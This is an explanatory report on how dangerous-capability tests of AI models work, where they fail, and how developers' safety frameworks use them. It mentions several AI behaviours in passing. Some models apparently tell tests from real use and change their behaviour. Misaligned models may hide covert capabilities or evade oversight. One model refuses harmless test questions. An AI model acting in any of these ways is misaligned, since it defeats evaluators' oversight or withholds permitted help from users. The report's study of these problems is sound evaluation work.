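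A growing number of models could make the shortage worse. According to the Future of Life Institute page, the drafters also warned that hundreds of models might exceed the computation threshold within a few years, although they had written the chapter with only a small number of providers in mind. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, make it easier for developers to contest their classification, or limit enforcement to risks specific to the most advanced models. Each option would leave the AI Office's evaluators more time for the models most likely to need evaluation.

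## How do dangerous-capability evaluations work, and where do they fail?

Dangerous-capability evaluations use safer tasks that resemble parts of a dangerous job, because testers can't ask a volunteer to do something like make a nerve agent. Testers then argue from the results to what would happen in a real attempt. Success on a realistic task shows that the model has an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have prompted it poorly, given it the wrong tools or stopped too soon.

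### From a threat scenario to a threshold

Anthropic applies two thresholds of very different difficulty in its biological testing. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged that the model could not yet replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons.

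Each judgment begins with a threat scenario that specifies who the attacker is, what they want and what currently stops them. A person with basic training who wants to copy a known weapon mostly lacks practical know-how, while a well-equipped team that wants a new weapon lacks a few exceptional specialists. The scenario determines which tests are relevant, because a model that can answer every textbook question might greatly help the person with basic training and be no use to the team.

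Next, the testers choose proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for dangerous work. For the lower threshold, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes the Virology Capabilities Test. MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision appeared on the forum LessWrong. The newest automated test for the higher threshold that MCNAIR knew of was a task in designing RNA sequences, which Anthropic had introduced in May 2026 with an earlier model. Designing RNA is only one of the many skills a weapons programme needs, so even a perfect score would leave most of the scenario untested.

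The third step is elicitation. The testers may give the model specialist software, more time to reason, several attempts, or instructions that experts have refined. They also need a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible.

Testers then need a baseline for the score. They can give specialists the same questions to see whether the model answers as well as they do. Or they can recruit two groups of novices, give one group the model and the other only the internet, and compare their results. The second comparison measures uplift, which is close to the "marginal risk" that SIIA wanted the Code to recognise, but it costs far more and takes much longer.

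Scoring is simple for multiple-choice questions and harder for anything else. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used one AI model to mark the answers of 18 others to 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A second model audited the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3 per cent as possibly right. That error rate is low, but these questions have short, undisputed answers, whereas someone marking a written plan for growing a virus has no such answer key.

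Finally, someone has to decide whether the results show that the model has crossed a threshold, and developers base a release's safeguards on that decision. Anthropic held its conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR urged the company to develop new tests for the higher threshold with third parties, expand the evaluations that involve people, and conduct independent risk assessments. Studies with people would help most at this step, because the threshold concerns what experts could achieve with the model's help, which automated tests of the model alone don't measure.

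Cyber evaluations need a shorter chain of reasoning, because a practice network can closely resemble a real one.

### Four uses of the same test

One convincing success is enough to show that a model has a capability, though testers must check that it did not reproduce the answer from its training data. Weak instructions, missing tools and too few attempts all make success less likely, so a success despite them is more convincing.

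When a test finds no sign of a dangerous capability, any of those defects could explain the result. To rule the capability out, the developer has to show that its testers would have found it if the model had it. That requires some idea of the best performance anyone could get from the model, including people who will have access to it for years after the test.

Comparing two models is easier than measuring either one, because errors that affect both equally cancel out. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. The Code's exemption for similar models also relies on comparison. Such conclusions depend on the reference model having been assessed correctly. If Mythos 5 had already crossed the threshold, Sonnet 5 could be less capable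 and still have crossed it too.

To judge safeguards, testers try to get past a model's refusals and filters. A successful attack reveals a hole that the developer can fix. An unsuccessful attack does not prove that the safeguard has no holes, and a safeguard can also stop working after the test. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name, notes one such case. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, which the company had not noticed at the time. It then raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

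Refusals can also distort tests of ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer Kelly and colleagues' harmless questions 1.6 per cent of the time, which cut its consistency score from 67.4 to 63 per cent. To measure what a model can do, testers have to count refusals separately.

### Why sixty failures prove so little

Suppose a model attempts a hacking task 60 times, independently, and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^60. This probability is at least 5 per cent when p is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9 per cent. So the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 5 per cent. For any run of n failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by n.

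A 5 per cent success rate would be alarming. At that rate, an attacker who could try 60 times would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Suppose the model's true success rate is 0.1 per cent. Sixty attempts would all fail 94 per cent of the time (0.999^60), and the testers would probably report that the model can't do the task. Yet someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row. Running that many attempts is affordable for a short question but expensive for a task that takes an AI agent a day.

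A model's low success rate is less of an obstacle to attackers who can tell when it has succeeded. A hacker can run a model's code and see whether it works, so one good answer in a thousand may be enough. A novice in a laboratory often can't tell good advice from bad, and each mistake may waste weeks, so the model has to be right nearly every time.

Kelly and colleagues measure both properties, scoring the chance that at least one of k attempts is right and the chance that all k are right. For independent attempts with success rate p, these are 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time therefore has a 61 per cent chance of getting 16 answers in a row right. In their data, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single attempts and by 29.4 points when a model had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each.

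The calculations above also assume that the 60 attempts are independent. If the testers forgot to give the model a tool it needed, all 60 attempts share that defect, and the testers learn little more from all of them than from the first. Rewording the task can affect the results as much. Kelly and colleagues wrote every question in four versions that required the same reasoning. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three versions together produced 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts. Testers who had used only the version that most models failed could easily have concluded that most of these models lacked the skill.

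Many of the models solved at least one version in each of the 136 sets of questions, but they might not do so every time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their true success rate extends down to 97.3 per cent.

### Too little elicitation

Developers can adjust how long many current models reason before answering. Kelly and colleagues found that raising Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the share of question sets it answered with complete consistency from 35.3 to 67.6 per cent. Gemini 3.6 Flash's share was 8 per cent with reasoning switched off and 44.7 per cent at high effort.

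The effect of lower effort on scores varies too much for a standard correction. With less effort, Gemini 4 Carbon lost 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3.1 points on tasks about images. Low effort reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's score by at least 18 points but had no measurable effect on Gemini 4 Neon's, so Astra went from 6.6 points ahead of Neon at full effort to more than ten points behind. Testers who limit elicitation can therefore rank models in the wrong order.

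These figures measure how consistently the models solved the sets. Because the questions were easy, nearly every model could solve nearly every set at least once at any level of effort. On a task at the edge of a model's ability, low effort might hide the skill altogether, but this study can't show how often that happens.

People using a model can also fail to draw out its full capabilities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave some novices access to AI models and others only the internet, then tested both groups on eight sets of tasks relevant to biological security. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the others (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

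The two usual ways of testing err in opposite directions. Testing the model alone may overstate what a beginner could get from it, while a trial with beginners may understate what a skilled user could get, or what the same beginners could get after some practice.

### Tests that measure something else

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles about language model tests, all from leading conferences, to see how well the test designers had addressed this. It described the science of evaluating these models as "still in its early stages" and said shared standards were urgently needed. It warned that weak links between a test's tasks and the ability it claims to measure can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misdirected policy.

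The review independently supports what SIIA and Microsoft told officials, and it rests on far more evidence than either offered. But it covers language-model benchmarks in general, not dangerous-capability evaluations specifically. The reviewers responded with a checklist for designing better tests.

Researchers can check validity with statistics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two criteria from the social sciences. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). In the simplest mathematical version, each score is a hidden ability multiplied by a weight, plus an error specific to that test. If two virology tests with standardised scores each have a weight of 0.8, their scores should have a correlation of 0.64.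 If both correlate just as strongly with a history exam, they are probably measuring general knowledge.

This check requires scores from many models on several tests of each ability. That is feasible for mathematics, where there are plenty of tests, but much harder for weapons work, where there are few tests and developers have good reasons to keep their contents secret.

Flawed questions are a more ordinary problem. Kelly and colleagues first dropped every set in which fewer than three out of four people could answer the original question. They then audited the remaining 251 sets and discarded 115 (46 per cent), mainly because a question was ambiguous, the official answer was wrong or a reworded version had changed the task. That share probably overstates the problem elsewhere, because they had selected questions that models got wrong, which are more likely to be faulty. But errors are harder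 to find in a virology exam than in these questions, which an ordinary adult can check in about a minute.

Expert baselines can also mislead because different questions are difficult for people and for models. Kelly and colleagues compared the two across 19 types of question and found a correlation of −0.64, so types that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. People did worst on mathematics and best on images, while models did the reverse. Misread images accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. A model that beats virologists on a written exam may therefore still be unable to tell from a photograph why a cell culture failed.

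*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an "evaluation gap" and says that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's authors, chaired it. According to a press release on the report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour in response.

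### Tests that every strong model passes

Once a model passes every task in a test, the test is saturated and can no longer show that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer has argued that its model can't automate research because it fails a set of programming tasks. If a new model passes them all, the developer can't make that argument about the new model. Passing doesn't prove that the new model can automate research either, because the tasks may have been much easier than the real work. The developer needs a harder test or another kind of evidence.

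In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the relevant tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion.

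Staff who use a model every day may know more about its weaknesses than any test can show. But 16 people is a small sample. Even if all of them had agreed, the calculation used for the hacking task gives a range in which up to 17 per cent of similar colleagues could have disagreed. All 16 also work for the company whose model they were judging.

The problem persisted into the summer. The blog post on Anthropic's August report notes that the company's best task-based evaluations had saturated and that it was now less confident in rating the risk from automated research as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That threshold is meant to give warning before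 the danger arrives, yet four months later outside experts with extensive access still could not tell whether the models had crossed it.

Harder tests exist, such as MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI. In it, an AI agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Tests this hard take a great deal of work to build, and according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), current agents can already complete some tasks of this kind that would take people weeks.

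### Small studies of human uplift

Trials with people come closest to the biological threat scenario. Until recently, studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare, and those that existed were short or had ten participants or fewer, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

In a trial with ten people, chance alone can produce a large gap between groups. Suppose five people work with AI and five without, and four of the first group succeed but only one of the second. If AI made no difference, and the same five people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would still produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, 21 per cent of the time.

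A result that seems reassuring is even weaker evidence. If none of the five people with AI succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, again with 95 per cent confidence, so the trial gives a developer almost no evidence of safety.

The 2026 laboratory study is the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with dual-use biology, meaning skills that serve both medicine and weapons. The researchers registered their design in advance and fixed their statistical plan before they knew who had used AI, and independent judges assessed the results. These precautions make it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards, which is a risk when a study's sponsor wants a particular answer.

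Zhang and colleagues measured their larger effect on computer tasks. It is good evidence that AI can help novices find and apply biological knowledge. The participants did not have to keep cells alive, notice contamination or repeat a failed procedure, so the study can't show how many would have managed the physical work. The multiplier also has to be read alongside the novices' starting accuracy, because a fourfold increase could take them from 5 to 20 per cent or from 20 to 80.

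Both studies will become outdated. The title of the laboratory trial dates its models to mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. A finding of little help would apply only to the models in the trial, whereas a finding of substantial help would remain useful because later models are unlikely to help less.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case on misalignment

Capabilities unrelated to weapons are also hard to rule out. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The first claim in Anthropic's case is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

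Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had concluded. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

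Their agreement rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or training. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had cited limited capabilities as one reason for a similar conclusion. The reassurance therefore depends on ruling capabilities out and will weaken as models improve. Anthropic had already raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

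The review has limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they criticised the company's argument without testing its models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions in response to its comments.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is harsher about the field as a whole. She calls the science of loss-of-control risk "to put it generously, nascent". Microsoft had also used the word "nascent" in opposing compulsory outside assessment. The field has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on alignment tests, outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made it safer or only taught it to pass. Cotra wants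 companies to disclose more of their evidence because she thinks nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments.

### What has improved since 2024

Outside evaluators now have much more access to AI companies' models and information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. Meta took part although it had refused to sign the Code. METR later wrote that deeper access had let it put limits on how large the risk could be without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It also came to prefer assessing a whole company regularly to testing one model at a time. The Code's rules on external evaluation before release still require model-by-model tests.

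The public may learn little even when evaluators have access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

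Methods have improved as well. The two biology studies of 2026 are far more informative than trials with ten people, and researchers now have practical ways to check whether a test is valid and whether a model succeeds consistently. Developers have become more careful about what they infer. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of a system card. An overall assessment is more realistic than a yes-or-no verdict, but it is harder for outsiders to disprove.

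The models have improved faster than the tests. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct". In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, models reach the top of a new test's scale sooner, and a careful trial with human participants is more likely to have tested an outdated model by the time its results appear.

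### Which uses are dependable

| Use | Dependable in 2025? | Dependable in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a capability is present | Yes for work on a computer, poorly for laboratory work | Yes for work on a computer, better for laboratory work |
| Ruling a capability out | Only if the model failed much easier tasks | Rarely for the strongest models |
| Comparing models | Yes, with equal elicitation and unsaturated tests | Yes for large differences on the tests that remain hard |
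| Judging safeguards | For finding holes, not for showing that there are none | The same |

Industry's complaint that the science was immature was thus fair in 2025 if it meant that developers could seldom prove a model safe by testing. It was much less fair about detecting danger, because a well-designed test could already reveal that a model had a worrying skill, particularly in hacking, where success is easy to verify.

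In 2025, a developer could often show that its best model failed simple tasks and infer that it also couldn't do harder, more dangerous ones. The strongest models now pass many of those simple tasks, so this inference works mainly for weaker models.

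## How do developers' own safety frameworks use these evaluations?

Developers use safety frameworks to turn test results into decisions about a model, such as whether to strengthen safeguards, restrict its release or not release it. Testers can seldom rule an ability out, so how the developer responds to unclear results matters a lot. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each added safeguards to a model that may not have needed them. In 2026, both companies changed how they make such decisions.

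### From threshold to decision

For biological weapons, for example, a developer first sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use such a weapon. It then chooses the safeguards that a model with this ability needs. These include filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and security measures to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters. Staff test new models, preferably early enough to leave time to prepare. Senior managers then use the results to decide whether to release the model, limit who can use it, or hold it back.

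According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024, four days before companies at a summit in Seoul made an international pledge to adopt such policies.

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, to monitor how close their models came to these thresholds, and to decide in advance what they would do if a model crossed one. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the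 risk below the threshold.

The companies could base their thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model, but it had to be possible to assess whether a model had breached them. That condition has proved hard to meet, as the dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows.

The signatories also reserved the right to change their methods "given the evolving state of the science", as long as they explained the changes publicly. So, six months before the first draft of the Code, they promised to act on evaluations while acknowledging in the same document that the methods were unsettled.

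The pledge was voluntary. The UK government announced that the companies would publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. METR (2025) counted twelve published policies that March, including one from Nvidia, which had not signed the pledge in Seoul.

Developers' frameworks varied in quality. xAI (2025) published a draft on 10 February that it expected to apply only to "future models not currently in development". The company planned an update within three months, but dated the next version 20 August (xAI, 2025), more than three months late.

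### Seven frameworks compared

Most of the frameworks date from while the Code was being negotiated. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect two weeks after drafting began. In February, Google DeepMind (2025) issued the second version of its framework, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their first frameworks. In April, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the trial version that OpenAI (2023) had adopted sixteen months earlier.

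Later documents have replaced most of these frameworks. The current ones include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the policy announced in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and a framework from xAI (2026). Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has no known successor.

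| Developer | During the negotiations | In late 2026 | Risks covered | What a result triggers | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Stronger safeguards; delay only in certain competitive situations | Must review heavily redacted reports on the most capable models |
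| OpenAI | Trial version, then version 2 from April 2025 | Version 2, with a rewrite announced in August 2026 | Biology and chemistry, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Used if OpenAI thinks a release needs deeper testing and it is feasible |
| Google DeepMind | Version 1.0, then 2.0 from February 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, misalignment, AI research | Review of safeguards before release, tighter security | "Where required or appropriate" |
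| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons; more since 2026 | In 2025, High: no release. Critical: development stops | Help to work out threat scenarios |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Revised version, February 2026 | Weapons, cyberattack, advanced autonomy | No deployment until safeguards lower a high risk | Qualified experts, as appropriate |
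| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | The same | Weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research | No deployment without suitable safeguards | METR gave feedback on the framework |
| xAI | Draft, February 2025 | Version of 30 June 2026 | Malicious use, loss of control | In August 2025, limits on rates of bad answers | May receive unredacted information |

The thresholds are worded similarly, but they leave developers a lot of discretion. OpenAI's High level covers models that make existing routes to severe harm easier, and its Critical level covers models that open new ones. Two careful people could disagree about where a given model belongs. Anthropic kept its working definition partly secret. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records that Anthropic was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and kept a list of worrying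 weapons-related capabilities, which it shared only with selected organisations. There are good reasons not to publish a list of useful steps towards a bioweapon, but without it outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed the threshold.

xAI chose a different kind of threshold. In its August 2025 version, xAI required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. Such figures are easy to check. They measure how well the safeguards hold and how the model tends to behave, so xAI could meet them without establishing what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. xAI now groups the behaviours it tests into vulnerability to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and skills with dangerous uses.

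The companies also disagree about which risks belong in a framework. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer test models for persuasion and manipulation before release, and would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring their use. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its framework. By then the Code required signatories to assess that risk.

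Most of the provisions on outside testing let the developer decide when to use it. The independent analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest version's new capability levels and stronger security but criticises its reliance on internal judgment "with limited external accountability". Anthropic's provisions are the most detailed: its reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, should not depend on it for all of their income, and may publish criticism. Yet Anthropic calls external review an experiment because "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for it. All of these companies except Meta have signed the Code's safety chapter, so its stricter rule on external evaluation also applies to them.

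The Code has also affected how companies write their frameworks. xAI cites it as the source of its terminology, and Google DeepMind now refers to "high-impact capabilities", a phrase from the Act. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for the EU Code and Californian law. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models used only internally that might evade oversight. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in a separate document. A company that does this can rewrite its voluntary policy without changing its obligations to the AI Office.

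*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. It calculated that a company could reach 52 per cent by adopting the best practices already in use among the twelve. A lack of methods therefore can't explain why companies scored below 52 per cent. The criteria are demanding, though, because those older industries have had decades of accidents to learn from.

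The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the best overall grade but ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, because OpenAI ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a wider range of outside testers. xAI fell from fourth to seventh place and received a failing grade.

### What the companies concede about testing

Anthropic made the most specific admission in October 2024, as drafting of the Code was beginning. Its first policy had required tests to show that a model was safe with a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective computation, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. The company dropped the figure because, according to its changelog, evaluation science was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the right buffer. It also dropped a rule that testers should use 1 per cent of a model's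 computation for elicitation. It replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

Anthropic's public history of its policy (2026) lists failures from the policy's first year. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason in writing or keeping the best of several answers. One round finished three days late because the testers were improving their elicitation. Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six because it thought rushed tests were worse than less frequent ones. That is reasonable if models change slowly, but a longer interval gives a model more time to cross a threshold unnoticed.

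Meta wrote in its February 2025 framework that evaluation science was not robust enough to provide definitive quantitative measures of risk, so senior staff would weigh the evidence instead. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk fell far short of what was needed, and gave this as a reason to adopt a framework.

Microsoft expects to revise its framework significantly and to apply better evaluation techniques "as they mature". Amazon promises updates as the science behind evaluations advances. Google DeepMind and xAI are less specific about testing and expect changes as new risks and uses emerge. None of the seven companies made better science a condition for having a framework.

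### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, the strictest set it had defined in detail. The threshold for requiring them was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model, but could no longer do so for Opus 4.

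One reason was a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Opus 4's system card, participants who used the model scored 63 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for those who had only the internet. Participants with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, and Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 had not reached the threshold. The trial could not show that Opus 4 was dangerous, because making a weapon takes much more than a good written plan, but the gap in scores was large enough to undermine a confident claim that the model was safe.

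Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold or else apply safeguards. It could not show this for Opus 4, so it added filters that screen questions and answers for help with these weapons, and limited how fast data can leave its systems to make the model harder to steal. It also concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, so the same evidence was good enough to rule out an extreme capability but not a moderate one.

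Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal the weights. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees capable of such a theft hardly affected the risk. That may be correct, but Anthropic didn't need any outside body's agreement to change the standard just before it had to meet it.

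Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most quick biology tests, but that these results do not strongly support a claim that the risk is high or low. The company calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results "remain ambiguous".

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI reached a similar decision on 17 July 2025, a week after the final Code appeared. It treated ChatGPT agent, a new product that could browse the web and operate a virtual computer for a user, as High in biology and chemistry. This was the first time it had applied that level to a release. A model is High in this category if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat.

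OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but was taking a precautionary approach. It had warned a month earlier that it expected its coming models to reach the High level, so it had time to prepare. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations about biology, and set up procedures for banning people who tried to misuse it. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for ways around these safeguards and found several, which OpenAI then fixed.

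Both companies released their models with safeguards, even though tests had not proved the models dangerous. They could take this precaution because they had already built the safeguards. Unnecessary safeguards would use some computing power and annoy some legitimate biologists, while a missed danger could contribute to mass deaths. Because these harms were so unequal, the companies could decide on the basis of an inconclusive test.

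If the safeguards did not exist, the precaution would be much harder to take, because a company that could not rule out the danger would have to stop. Anthropic faced this problem the following year.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, published on 24 February, it separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. It put the strictest safeguards in the recommendations, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

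Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, models approached thresholds without clearly passing them, and Anthropic wrote that evaluation science "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers". It could still take precautions itself, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same.

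Anthropic's two further reasons were that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards at the higher levels. As an example of such a safeguard, it cited a security standard from the research organisation RAND, meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND itself had judged the standard "currently not possible". In the introduction to its current policy, Anthropic gives competition as the reason. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

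Better tests would have solved only part of the problem. A conclusive finding of danger might have persuaded governments to act, but it would not have made the required level of security achievable or stopped a competitor. But because the tests were uncertain and the safeguards unachievable, the old policy would have forced Anthropic to pause when it could not prove a model safe, without conclusive evidence of danger to show its rivals or investors.

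Under the new policy, Anthropic will delay development or release if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors can make a strong safety case and it can't yet match their precautions. It can still pause in other situations, but it hasn't committed to doing so. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that some commitments remain unconditional, including keeping at least the Opus 4 protections for models that reach the chemical and biological thresholds. Anthropic also added a requirement to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months.

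This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, in which Anthropic agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. The pledge let signatories change how they met the commitments if they explained why, and Anthropic did explain. But allowing a company to proceed above its threshold changes the commitment itself.

Other developers had already qualified their commitments. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Fortune reported that OpenAI's April 2025 framework would let it consider releasing a model that posed a critical risk if a rival had already released a comparable model.

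### A threshold met on expectations

Two weeks before it rewrote its policy in February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on possible sabotage by the model anyway, as a partial precaution.

A model crosses the current threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

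Because progress compounds, doubling its rate more than doubles the result. In the policy's example, computation and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate must match two normal years of progress, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The normal rate is a judgment, since Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without much help from AI.

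Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July revision excluded the case in which AI speeds up research but other sources of progress slow down, leaving the total pace unchanged. Anthropic wrote that the threshold, which it meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement by AI, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

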